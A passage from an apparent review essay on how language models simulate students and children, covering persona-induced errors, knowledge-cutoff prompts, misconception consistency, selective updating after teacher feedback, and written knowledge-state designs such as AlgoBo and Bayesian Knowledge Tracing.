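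The two scenarios are standard tests in psychology, so the models' training data probably described them and the ages at which children fail them. A model therefore has far more information about how to play a "three-year-old" than a "weak student." Milička and colleagues also compared the simulated children with published research rather than testing children themselves. These limitations do little to weaken the central result, which is that the same model answered worse when it played a younger child. A model can therefore have the information needed to answer correctly and still give a wrong answer in character.

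They also varied temperature, the setting that controls how often a model departs from the most likely continuation, and found no consistent effect. This is some evidence against the explanation that models favor the most likely answer, although these questions had only two common answers, so fewer wrong answers competed with each other.

GPT-4's excess accuracy is also the best evidence here that assistant training is partly to blame, but that evidence isn't strong. Milička and colleagues suspected reinforcement learning because earlier work had found a similar distortion in newer, more heavily trained models. But GPT-4 was also the more capable model, and they couldn't get a version without assistant training for comparison. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that models without this training tend to shift between voices and personalities, while assistants keep to a role. A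 model without it might therefore play a weak pupil more readily but soon drop the role.

### Forgetting everything after a date

A date is one of the simplest knowledge boundaries. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, studied prompts that tell a model to answer as if nothing after a certain year had happened. This matters in forecasting because when a model is tested on old share prices, its training data may already include what happened next. The basic prompt, taken from earlier work, is much more forceful than "you are a weak student". It gives a date when the model's memory ends and tells the model to assume that it never learned anything later, however obvious it seems.

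Asai and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b on three sets of questions. The factual questions were about things that have changed, such as whether El Salvador has adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. The word questions required definitions of words that were new or had changed their meaning. The counterfactual questions were about things that an unexpected later event, such as a cancellation, had altered. For the factual and counterfactual sets, Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all the models answered correctly without a cutoff, so ignorance of what really happened couldn't explain a failure.

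With the basic prompt, the models gave the right answer for the cutoff on 65% to 81% of factual questions but only 39% to 62% of counterfactual ones. An example from the paper suggests why. Asked what year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for as of 2019, a model may answer 2021, the year to which the organisers later postponed them, instead of 2020. The model could have recognised a question about the postponement as being about something after the cutoff, but this question doesn't mention it. To avoid the mistake, the model has to recognise that the 2021 date is a consequence of an event after the cutoff.

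Raphael's subtraction is similar. Telling a model that he doesn't understand borrowing may well keep borrowing out of his explanations. But the model may still have him answer 57 to "What is 182 − 125?", because the word "borrowing" doesn't appear in the question, even though the answer depends on it.

Asai and colleagues then had the models write something before answering. These are the percentages of counterfactual questions for which each model chose the right answer given the cutoff. Guessing would score 25%.

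| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cutoff prompt | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| Think step by step | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| Make a plan, then solve | 36.4% | 31.7% | 56.4% |
| Restate the cutoff | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Recall relevant facts with their years | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Restate the cutoff, then recall facts | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Recall facts, then restate the cutoff | 50.2% | 59.7% | 71.2% |

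GPT-4o did much worse when prompted to think step by step. It gave the real-world answer to 71% of the counterfactual questions, up from 43% with the basic prompt. In one published example, the model's memory is supposed to end in 2004, and it has to choose when YouTube launched its Partner Program. The right option is "Never launched", but the model's reasoning included the facts that YouTube began in 2005 and started the programme in 2007, and it chose 2007. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning about the question leads the model to retrieve later facts and base its answer on them. The step-by-step prompt barely affected gpt-oss-120b, perhaps because that model reasons before answering anyway.

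The model needed only one short sentence to restate the cutoff. On the YouTube question, it wrote that its knowledge ended on 31 December 2004 and then chose "Never launched". Across the counterfactual set, GPT-4o's share of real-world answers fell to 23%. Asai and colleagues think that restating the limit turns an outside instruction into a statement the model has made about itself, which it is more likely to follow throughout its answer. That may be right, but a reminder from the user just before the answer might work as well, and they didn't test one.

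Restating the cutoff also didn't help everywhere. On the word questions, it gained less than two percentage points. When asked to define "flash mob" with only pre-2003 knowledge, the model gave the correct cutoff and then the full modern definition.

In a further test, Asai and colleagues asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The events ran from the 13th century to the 21st, and Llama could date all of them correctly when it had no cutoff. The basic prompt succeeded 72% of the time. Restating the cutoff raised this to 82%, and restating it and then recalling facts raised it to 90%. Step-by-step reasoning also reached 82% in this test. Recalling facts suits this task because the question names the event and the model needs its date to answer. But the right answer was always "No", so a prompt that only made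 Llama more likely to say no would also have scored well.

### Ability or disposition

Much of a model's failure to hold back comes from its disposition rather than a lack of ability. Restating a cutoff removes no knowledge from the model, yet one sentence doing so can cut GPT-4o's leaks on counterfactual questions by almost half, so the model could already have avoided many of them. The characters who recognised a boundary and crossed it anyway are further evidence, as is the fact that Jiang and colleagues' model predicted students better than it played them.

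Making the mistakes a real pupil would make is a different problem, and here models do seem to lack the ability. Li and colleagues also had their models rate the difficulty of each exam question as outside observers, with the correct answers supplied. They then compared each model's ranking with the real difficulty on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.28, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.44. The models weren't playing a role, so the low scores can't be explained by a failure to stay in character. The models simply predicted poorly what people find hard. A developer who gets such a model to make mistakes may still get mistakes that no pupil would make.

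### Whether stronger models are less faithful

Studies of model capability seem to contradict each other, but they measured quite different things.

| Study | Persona | Cases | What the researchers scored | Stronger models were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One line, such as "weak student" | Questions from four exams | Change in exam score | No easier to weaken |
| Acquaye and colleagues | Grade and skill level | 631 maths questions | Match with real pupils' success rate on each question | Often worse |
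| Milička and colleagues | Age, or a real transcript | Two psychology tests | Improvement with the child's age | Closer overall, but sometimes too accurate |
| Xu and colleagues | Detailed profile of one pupil | Earlier leaks by GPT-5.3-chat | Whether the reply fitted the profile | Generally better |

Acquaye and colleagues make the clearest case against strong models. Their best results came from Google's Gemma models, which solved between 56% and 83% of the questions without a persona. Llama-3.3-70B and the larger Qwen models solved over 90% and imitated real classes less well. They suggest that a model needs to find the questions difficult itself. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) adds that a model that gets nearly everything right can't show which questions are harder, but one that is too weak makes errors unrelated to what real candidates find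 hard.

The gap between Gemma and the other models may reflect model family more than strength, though. Llama-3-8B solved 81% of the questions, slightly fewer than Gemma-3-27B, but matched real pupils far less closely, at 0.42 to 0.44 against at least 0.70. Qwen3-4B solved 93% and matched pupils better than Llama-3-8B did, at 0.58 to 0.62. Within the Gemma family, the stronger models mostly matched pupils as well as the weaker ones or better. If strength made pupils harder to imitate, the weaker models should have done better.

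The score also measures whether a model puts the questions in the right order of difficulty, regardless of how many it answers correctly. A simulated class could therefore match real pupils well on this measure even if its test results were 30 points too high. That is enough to identify the hardest questions in a test, but it doesn't help a teacher who is talking to Raphael.

Xu and colleagues asked a question closer to what that teacher needs to know. Raphael's profile states his rule, so a model can work out his answer by following it, and stronger models tend to follow detailed instructions better. The test cases were GPT-5.3-chat's own failures, which makes that model look worse relative to the others. But this doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 would do better than GPT-4o, since neither produced the original failures.

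The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that capability helps only when the persona determines the answer. A model told only to play a "weak student" makes mostly accidental errors, and stronger models make fewer of them. With Raphael's rule, the model can produce the error deliberately. A long profile isn't enough by itself. Jiang and colleagues' long profiles described a student's record and habits but not how that student would get a particular question wrong. A proper test would give the same set of weak and strong models both kinds of persona on the same questions, which none of these studies did.

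Even some recent models are exceptions. GPT-5.5, for example, has a larger compliance gap than GPT-4o on people from outside the character's world. A stronger model also has more facts to leak.

### What the reasoning is about

Extra reasoning has had equally mixed results. It halved GPT-4o's score on the counterfactual questions and improved Llama's on the historical events. In Xu and colleagues' replays, it made no reliable difference to GPT-5.5.

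The results make more sense if the effect of reasoning depends on what the model reasons about. A model that reasons about 182 − 125 will probably write down 57, and must then ignore that answer to play Raphael. If it reasons about Raphael instead, it may write down his rule, which leads to 63. Restating a cutoff is also reasoning about the character, and so is explaining child development before playing a child, the prompt that worked best for GPT-4. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo's simulated children no longer improved with age as expected, perhaps because a weak model can describe a limit without being able to apply it.

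This interpretation combines studies that used different models and tasks, and results from step-by-step prompts in 2024 are only a rough guide to models that developers have since trained to reason. Still, it suggests that having the model write down what the character knows and would do before it receives the problem might help, and this is easy to try.

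## Mistakes that belong to the character

A model that plays a pupil and answers 63 to 182 − 125 has matched the pupil's mistake on one problem. The pupil would make that mistake because of a misconception, which also affects what the pupil writes on the next problem and what a teacher would have to say to correct it. An error is faithful to the character if it follows from a misconception the character continues to hold, recurs wherever that misconception applies, and stops only after feedback that addresses the misconception.

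### The same mistake on the next problem

Three invented pupils make subtraction mistakes for different reasons. Ana takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Given 182 − 125, Ben subtracts the tens first (180 − 120 = 60), sees that 2 and 5 differ by 3, and adds the 3 instead of subtracting it. Carl knows how to subtract but makes careless mistakes on half the problems.

| Problem | Correct | Ana | Ben | Carl |
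|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 − 125 | 57 | 63 | 63 | 57 |
| 186 − 125 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 51 |
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| 325 − 74 | 251 | 351 | 251 | 261 |

Ben and Carl both get two problems right, so their scores are the same. But Carl's mistakes can fall on any problem, including 186 − 125, which needs no borrowing. In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) require a realistic simulated student to reproduce the misconception where it applies and to correctly solve problems that the misconception doesn't affect.

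A single wrong answer may not identify the misconception either. Ben Zeev uses 63 − 29 = 46 to illustrate the smaller-from-larger bug, but Ana and Ben both get 46, and their answers differ only on 325 − 74. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) addresses this problem by generating different lines of reasoning that lead to the same student error.

The misconception should also persist when the problem is reworded. In MalruleLib, a collection of executable misconceptions by Chen and colleagues, a pupil who borrows without reducing the next column gets 124 for 408 − 384. The same pupil should then say that a shop with 561 items has 45 left after selling 526. Chen and colleagues tested nine models, which scored 56% when the new problem kept the same form and 40% when it did not. A simulated pupil might therefore lose a misconception because the teacher reworded the sum as a story problem.

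### How consistent real pupils are

Real misconceptions are less consistent than Ana's. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that some pupils showed the same subtraction bug when retested two days later, and a few still showed it after six months. Others changed bugs in the middle of a test. One pupil began by borrowing without reducing any other column, then borrowed correctly on two problems, and later took the ten from the leftmost column regardless of where it was needed.

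VanLehn's explanation is that the pupil patched the same gap in knowledge in different ways. The pupil had probably learned borrowing on two-column problems, where the next column is also the leftmost one, and didn't know which of the two to borrow from when there were three columns.

In one study he cites, 49% of third-graders had stable subtraction bugs, compared with 27% of fourth-graders and 13% of fifth-graders. The share fell mainly because more of the older children knew the correct method. Errors in algebra seem to be no more stable. *Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra* found many unstable bugs and few stable ones.

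A simulated pupil who moves from one wrong answer to another related one may still be faithful to the character, but a pupil who suddenly borrows correctly in subtraction for no reason is much harder to defend.

### Feedback that should and shouldn't work

Suppose a teacher says only "Check your work." Carl will probably find his slip, because he knows the method. Ana will recheck the columns, confirm that 5 − 2 is 3 and 8 − 2 is 6, and write 63 again. She needs someone to tell her why she can't swap the digits. Selective updating, which separates learning from persona drift, means changing an answer only when feedback addresses the actual misconception.

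In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (May 2026), Do, Sonkar and Sachan tested whether language models update in this way. They took about 1,000 problems from each of two collections. The first, which they call Malrule, comes from MalruleLib. The second, Eedi, consists of multiple-choice questions from a British maths platform, with labels for the misconceptions behind the wrong options.

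Each problem came with a wrong answer and three kinds of feedback:

- Targeted feedback addresses the misconception behind the answer. For Ana, it could be "The top digit is smaller here, and you can't just swap them. What could you take from the next column?"
- Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception on the same topic, such as "Make sure the ones are lined up under the ones."
- Generic feedback was always the same message: "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

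GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote both the targeted and the misaligned feedback, with the same instructions to use at most three sentences and not reveal the answer. Only the misconception it had to address was different. If targeted feedback worked better, length and tone would therefore be unlikely explanations.

Do and colleagues then counted how often the simulated pupil switched to the correct answer, which they call a flip. With F_T, F_M and F_G as the flip rates after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is:

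SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

Suppose a faithful simulation of Ana switches to 57 in 80% of conversations with targeted feedback, 10% with misaligned feedback and 5% with generic feedback. Its score is 0.80 − ½(0.10 + 0.05) = 0.725. An unfaithful simulation that switches in 96%, 94% and 92% of conversations, respectively, scores 0.96 − ½(0.94 + 0.92) = 0.03. The second Ana corrects herself more often after targeted feedback, but she does so almost as often after misaligned or generic feedback.

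The score runs from −1 to 1 and needs to be read alongside the three rates. A pupil who never changes her mind scores 0, and so does one who always does. Moving from 63 to another wrong answer doesn't count as a flip, so the score doesn't penalise the kind of wandering VanLehn saw. But this also means a model too weak to find 57 can look faithful.

### Seven models that corrected themselves anyway

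Do and colleagues tested seven open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The basic prompt told the model that it was a student who had worked on the problem and believed its answer was correct. The prompt included the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. A "reflective" version also told the model to consider whether the feedback related to how the student had approached the problem.

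These are the results for Malrule. The flip rates are for the basic prompt.

| Model | F_T | F_M | F_G | SFS, basic prompt | SFS, reflective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
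| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Every model except the two Llama models switched to the right answer at least 92% of the time, whatever the teacher said. This was true on both datasets and with both prompts. On Eedi, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.11.

Do and colleagues had no human pupils for comparison, but a classroom trial gives some idea of how unusual these rates are. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi followed 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Pupils who got a question wrong and read a pre-written hint about that mistake got it right on the second attempt 65.4% of the time. Those who chatted with a human tutor got it right 91.2% of the time. Most of the simulated pupils therefore did as well after being told to "try again" as real pupils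 did after tutoring. The comparison is rough, because the questions and pupils differed and some of the real mistakes were surely slips.

The trial also suggests that a realistic score would be well below 1. A pupil who rules out the first answer and guesses among the other three options is right a third of the time. If a hint works in 65% of cases and other feedback leads only to guessing, the score is about 0.32.

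Even the best scores in the table owe little to the pupil's misconception. The formula can be rearranged as:

SFS = (F_T − F_M) + ½(F_M − F_G)

The first difference measures how much it matters that the feedback addresses the right misconception, and the second how much it matters that the feedback is specific. With the reflective prompt, Llama-3.3-70B flipped in 91% of targeted cases, 89% of misaligned ones and 66% of generic ones. Its score is therefore 0.02 + 0.115, and nearly all of it comes from responding more to detailed comments than to vague ones. Ana should care much more about whether the comment addresses her mistake.

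### Solving the problem again

Do and colleagues think that the models treat any sign of an error as a cue to drop the character and solve the problem themselves. In one of their examples, the problem is to find x when |x + 1| = −14, which is impossible because an absolute value is never negative. The simulated student has answered 13, and the teacher gives misaligned feedback, saying that the bars enclose the whole expression and that splitting it up leads to errors. Qwen3-80B-Thinking, playing the student, replies that it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, so there is no solution. The teacher hadn't mentioned that rule, so the model must have supplied it.

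To see how the students changed their minds, another model sorted the replies into six categories. Do and colleagues illustrate the categories with the subtraction problem 182 − 125.

| Category | What the pupil does |
|---|---|
| Correct flip | Changes to 57 and explains the borrowing |
| Sycophantic flip | Changes to 57 just because the teacher objected |
| Different wrong | Changes to another wrong answer, such as 53 |
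| Constructive pushback | Keeps 63 and defends it or asks why it is wrong |
| Passive maintain | Keeps 63 without engaging with the feedback |
| Confusion | Gives no clear answer |

Sycophantic flips were rare, although the study's title suggests that the problem is sycophancy, which usually means telling people what they want to hear. After all three kinds of feedback, most replies were correct flips, meaning that the student gave a sensible explanation as well as the right answer. Anyone reading one of these conversations would see a student who had learned something. The fault is visible only when the same student learns just as much from irrelevant advice.

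Do and colleagues also report that more capable models were less selective, but they measured capability by the flip rate after generic feedback. The score subtracts half of that rate, so some of the correlation comes from how the score is calculated. Chen and colleagues tested problem solving directly on MalruleLib. Llama-3.3-70B got 70.4% of the problems right, the best result of the nine models, yet it has one of the two highest selective scores here. The Llama models may simply be less inclined to solve a problem again.

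### Stating a misconception and then dropping it

Perhaps the models never committed to the misconception. To test this, Do and colleagues added a turn before the feedback, in which the model explained in one sentence why it had chosen the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the explanation was coherent and matched the misconception.

Several models, particularly the stronger ones, worked out a plausible reason for the error from the wrong answer alone. Ana, for example, would say, "I took the smaller number from the bigger one in each column." After the teacher's feedback, these models corrected themselves about as readily as before, and their scores stayed close to those from the single-turn test. Qwen3-4B explained errors poorly, and after feedback it more often became confused or switched to a new wrong answer.

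This resembles the characters who recognise a boundary and cross it anyway, except that here the model has stated the belief in the conversation. But one sentence of explanation is a weak commitment, because the model wrote it to justify a single answer and had no instruction to keep using the same method.

### Training a pupil to hold on

Do and colleagues next tried to train selective updating into two of the smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used three methods.

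Training began with supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini wrote three student replies to each piece of feedback. After targeted feedback, the student had to correct the answer and engage with the explanation. After the other two kinds of feedback, the student had to push back, keep the answer or express confusion. A judge model discarded replies that didn't meet these requirements, which left 7,096 examples for Malrule and 6,038 for Eedi.

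The second method, direct preference optimization (DPO), started from the fine-tuned model. It uses pairs of replies to the same feedback and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. The worse replies were the fine-tuned model's own failures, typically ones where it corrected a mistake it should have kept.

The third method also started from the fine-tuned model and trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, a judge checked which ones flipped, and training favoured the replies with higher rewards. After targeted feedback, the reward was 1 for a flip and −1 for anything else. After misaligned or generic feedback, it was −0.5 for a flip and 0.5 for anything else.

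These numbers make the average reward proportional to the Selective Flip Score:

- After targeted feedback, the average reward is F_T − (1 − F_T) = 2F_T − 1.
- After misaligned feedback, it is −½F_M + ½(1 − F_M) = ½ − F_M.
- After generic feedback, it is ½ − F_G by the same calculation.

If each kind of feedback is equally common, the overall average is a third of the sum. The constants cancel, leaving ⅓(2F_T − F_M − F_G), which is ⅔ of the SFS. The faithful Ana from earlier would average (0.60 + 0.40 + 0.45) / 3, or about 0.483, which is two-thirds of her score of 0.725. A model can't raise this average by being stubborn, because it loses as much after targeted feedback as it gains from the other two kinds together.

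The match is less exact in practice. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of replies, which cancels the difference between 1 and 0.5. The formula therefore describes the goal of the training better than the size of each step.

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement:

| Model | Dataset | SFS with reflective prompt | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Malrule | 0.01 | +0.555 |
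| Qwen3-4B | Eedi | 0.00 | +0.250 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Malrule | 0.14 | +0.447 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Eedi | 0.08 | +0.090 |

DPO generally changed little after that. GRPO helped more consistently. In three of the four cases, it raised the flip rate after targeted feedback without raising it after misaligned feedback. In the fourth, Llama on Eedi, it raised both rates. Models trained on one dataset also improved substantially on the other, so they hadn't just memorised particular problems.

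The results on Eedi are probably weaker because its misconceptions are so similar to one another. Do and colleagues count 155 misconception categories in Eedi and 21 in Malrule, and the misaligned feedback on Eedi concerns another wrong option for the same question. GPT-4o-mini also had trouble with these distinctions. The judge rejected 14.6% of its sample replies for Eedi but only 0.2% for Malrule.

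Part of the improvement may also have come from models learning to keep their answer whenever the generic feedback appeared, since its wording never varied. Do and colleagues say that the fine-tuned models handled generic feedback almost perfectly. Before training, Qwen3-4B had flipped after 96% of the generic messages on Eedi. Eliminating those flips alone would have raised its score by 0.48, nearly twice its actual gain. The Eedi results are therefore weak evidence that the model learned to recognise its own misconception. Qwen3-4B's gain on Malrule is better evidence, because a gain that large also required fewer flips after misaligned feedback.

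### How far the result reaches

Do and colleagues conclude that the failure is intrinsic to simulation by prompting. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because neither prompt told the model what the misconception was or asked it to keep the misconception until someone addressed it. A model given only "63" has to infer the pupil's misconception, and for many problems several misconceptions could produce the same answer. Feedback that is misaligned for Ana might be right for another pupil who also answered "63".

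Describing the misconception to a model might not be enough, though. The nine models Chen and colleagues tested averaged only 32.3% when given a description. They did better with a worked example, even though they had to infer the misconception from it. But the study tested whether a model could produce an error, and a model might still defend an error it was given.

Language models also wrote the specific feedback and judged the replies. In the main experiment, GPT-OSS-120B did both and was also one of the seven models tested. No teacher checked whether the targeted feedback would help a real child, or whether some of the misaligned feedback might help by accident. For example, "Remember to reduce the next column after you borrow" addresses a different mistake from Ana's, but she could still learn from it that borrowing exists.

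The flip rates may depend on how the answers were marked. GPT-OSS-120B solved 65% of the problems in Chen and colleagues' test, where a program compared the answers. In the Malrule experiment, it reached the right answer 93% of the time after being told only to try again. Do and colleagues excluded some problems, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison between the three kinds of feedback is more reliable than the rates, since the same judge marked the answers for all three.

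All the models were open, and the leading proprietary models have done much better than open ones at keeping a character from using forbidden information, so they might do better here too. All the problems were mathematical, with one correct answer to switch to. Opinions are harder to score this way, but *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that models were also poor at imitating how people change their beliefs after reading messages in a social media debate.

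### Learning something, or just repeating the answer

A corrected answer is only indirect evidence of learning. If a teacher tells Ana that the answer is 57, she may say "57" and still get 63 − 29 wrong. *StudentSim* measures whether a simulated student reaches the corrected response after reading guidance. This helps identify simulated students who can't learn, but one who corrects herself after any feedback would also score very well.

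Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026), in *AdaTutor*, separated the two by giving their simulated student a written knowledge state. One call to the model updated this record after feedback, and another wrote the student's reply from it. They tried five kinds of feedback on 40 cases. The record changed in all 40 after relevant feedback, and in none after a request to try again, irrelevant information, feedback about a different skill, or the answer alone.

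The student answered correctly 82.5% of the time when the teacher revealed the answer, but only 7.5% of the time when asked again without the answer in view. Relevant feedback raised accuracy from 5% to 67.7% on 300 new problems that needed the same skill.

The perfect split between 40 and 0 shows mainly that the model could follow its instructions. Ambati and colleagues had told it to leave the record alone after a retry request, irrelevant feedback or a bare answer, and never to change a skill that the feedback didn't address. But the model, Qwen2.5-32B, was only prompted and had no special training as a student. Prompting may therefore be enough for selective updating after all, if the prompt includes what the pupil believes and what would count as a reason to change it.

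## Deciding the answer from a written knowledge state

How well a written record like the one Ambati and colleagues used can control a character's answers depends on what the record contains and on whether a language model or an ordinary program decides the answer.

### What to write down

Yuan and colleagues want everyone who builds a simulated student to publish an Epistemic State Specification. It describes what knowledge the character can use, what causes the character's errors, and what can change the knowledge or the errors. Raphael's profile covers all three: the parts of arithmetic he knows, his rule of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, and how he goes back to that rule soon after a teacher gives him directions.

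Yuan and colleagues sort specifications into five levels. They classify five existing systems, none at the lowest or highest level, so the first and last examples here are only illustrations.

| Level | What the builders specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0, unspecified | Nothing about knowledge, errors or change | "You are a weak student" |
| E1, static bounded | A fixed set of skills, gaps or errors | A GPTeach student who is confused about variable scope for one session |
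| E2, curriculum-indexed | A state that moves with progress, such as a mastery score | Agent4Edu's learners, who improve with practice and forget over time |
| E3, misconception-structured | Misconceptions that cause the errors | A MATHVC pupil, whose record of the problem has quantities missing or wrongly related |
| E4, calibrated or learned | States and changes fitted to human data | A Raphael fitted to a year of real third-graders' answers |

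The levels combine whether a character has a definite misconception with whether it changes, and these two questions would be better kept apart. Yuan and colleagues say a system must meet the requirements of every level below its own, and E2 requires a state that updates. Yet they put Generative Students, a set of simulated test-takers whose profiles never change, at E3.

Yuan and colleagues' checklist for builders is more useful than the level. It covers which concepts the student lacks, where the program enforces that limit, and whether the same misconception produces similar errors on equivalent problems. A one-line persona doesn't specify the missing concepts. Yuan and colleagues have not tested whether systems that pass the checklist leak less knowledge that the student should lack.

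### A pupil who looks up what he has been taught

AlgoBo, a simulated student that beginners teach to program, is an early design that consults a written knowledge state before each reply. *Teach AI How to Code* (Jin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) first tested a version that had only a persona and a list of difficulties. Fifteen people new to Python taught it binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving what remains to be searched. Two-thirds of them found its competence awkward. It explained the material 133 times, while its teachers did so only 61 times, and one of them said, "He is so much smarter than me."

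The next version kept a knowledge state with two lists, one of facts in plain language and one of pieces of code. For each reply, GPT-4 carried out four operations:

1. Extract any new information from the last three messages.
2. Update the knowledge state by adding or correcting entries.
3. Retrieve the entries that bear on the conversation.
4. Compose a reply from those entries alone.

If GPT-4 retrieved nothing, AlgoBo said that he wasn't sure how to do that and asked for an explanation.

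Jin and colleagues tested AlgoBo with nine multiple-choice questions on each of three algorithms, filling in the knowledge state by hand.

| Contents of the knowledge state | Correct answers out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Facts | 5 |
| Facts and wrong code | 17 |
| Facts and correct code | 18 |

The zero is impressive, since even random guessing would have got some questions right. But the wrong code helped almost as much as the correct code. Jin and colleagues say AlgoBo followed the wrong code exactly, yet he answered all three coding questions about binary search correctly with it. Adding wrong code also raised his score on the nine questions about basic concepts from three to eight. GPT-4 probably recognised the algorithm from the faulty code and filled in the rest from its own knowledge, which is competence leakage.

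Teaching had a similar flaw. Starting with facts only, AlgoBo this time got 8 of the 27 questions right, and he still got 8 after an unrelated conversation. Correct teaching raised his score to 26, but wrong teaching also raised it, to 14. Wrong teaching after correct teaching left his score at 25. When the wrong teaching came first, the update step deleted false claims as true ones came in. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 dropped conflicting entries because it was instructed to keep the record short, and that it favoured the widely known version.

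All four operations rely on a model that already knows binary search, and at each one the model can correct errors it should only copy. A beginner who teaches AlgoBo something false may therefore never see the consequences, though seeing them is part of the point of learning by teaching.

### Predicting a pupil and being one

Changing the model's role can also help keep its own knowledge out of the answer. In *Generative Students*, Lu and Wang (2024) first asked GPT-4 to answer as a student who was confused about a rule, but it still got related questions right. When they asked it to act as a teacher predicting that student's answer, its choices fitted the student better. They report this as a lesson from writing their prompts and give no figures for the difference. It may help because a teacher who correctly predicts a wrong answer is still being accurate, so the model's training to be right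 no longer conflicts with the role.

The questions were about ten rules of thumb for judging user interfaces. Each profile listed the rules a student had mastered, the pairs the student confused and the rules for which there was no evidence about the student's knowledge. Sample questions with the student's earlier answers illustrated the mastered rules and confused pairs. For students with five mastered rules and one confused pair, GPT-4 predicted a correct answer 85.2% of the time when the correct answer was a mastered rule and neither confused rule was among the wrong options. It predicted a correct answer 11.0% of the time when the correct answer was one of the confused rules and the other was also an option.

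Lu and Wang compared 45 of these simulated students with 100 real ones on the same 20 questions. The two groups' average scores on each question correlated at 0.72. Some of the mismatch came from confusions missing from the profiles. On one question, 51 of the 67 real students who were wrong chose the same option, but no profile included the confusion behind it. GPT-4 also applied the listed confusions too widely. For example, about 25% of the simulated students chose one wrong answer that only 7% of the real students chose.

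*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* tested the teacher's role against a larger set of real answers, from 536 middle-school pupils who had each done 15 fraction subtractions. The prompt listed five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number (as in 4⅓ − 1⅔), marked each as mastered or not mastered, and briefly described what that meant. For each of the 32 possible skill profiles, the researchers compared the simulated pupils' average score with the score predicted for that profile by a statistical model fitted to the real pupils' answers.

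Across eight model configurations, the correlations ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, so the order was nearly right in every case, but the scores themselves were often off. Gemini 3.1 Pro was typically off by about 1.5 points out of 15, while Mistral Small 3.2 scored 4.2 points too low on average. Weaker models also had trouble at the top of the scale. Even with all five skills marked as mastered, Qwen 3.5 27B did only about as well as an average real pupil.

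The profiles also made the simulated pupils less alike. For 536 pupils, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five different patterns of right and wrong answers without profiles and 133 with them, compared with 267 among the real pupils. When the researchers drew profiles in the proportions they had estimated for the real pupils, the spread of ability usually came even closer to that of the real pupils. This is a step towards Yuan and colleagues' highest level, although the simulated pupils never learn. It is also a best case, because the proportions came from the same pupils used for comparison. The test has been public for years, so it may have been in the models' training data.

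Models can also follow a written profile when they give the pupil's answers themselves. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, gave Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o a list of skills, each marked present or missing, and tested them on fourth- and fifth-grade maths. They measured the typical distance between a pupil's accuracy on each skill and the target, which was 1 for a skill the pupil had and 0 for a missing one. With only instructions or only examples, the distance was 0.46 to 0.59, about what a pupil who got half of everything right would score. With both, it fell to 0.08 for fourth grade and 0.12 for fifth.

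A target of 0 is wrong for a multiple-choice test, though, because a child who knows nothing about fractions still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Claude got no fourth-grade fractions questions right when the profile marked that skill as missing. To miss every time, a model has to know the right answer and avoid it, so reaching that target depends on knowledge the pupil doesn't have.

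### From estimating knowledge to simulating it

Long before language models, tutoring programs kept written estimates of what pupils know. The best-known method is Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't. After every answer, it updates the probability that the pupil knows the skill, allowing for slips and lucky guesses.

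Suppose a program thinks there is a 60% chance that a pupil can borrow. It assumes a 5% chance of a slip and, on a four-option question, a 25% chance of a correct guess. If the pupil answers correctly, the new probability that she can borrow is:

(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.25) = 0.57 / 0.67 ≈ 0.85

If she answers wrongly, it is:

(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.75) = 0.03 / 0.33 ≈ 0.09

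The program then raises the figure slightly, because she may have learned something from the question.

A simulation does the reverse. Its designer chooses the probabilities, and the program produces answers that fit them. Producing the answers doesn't require a language model.

### Two draws for every step

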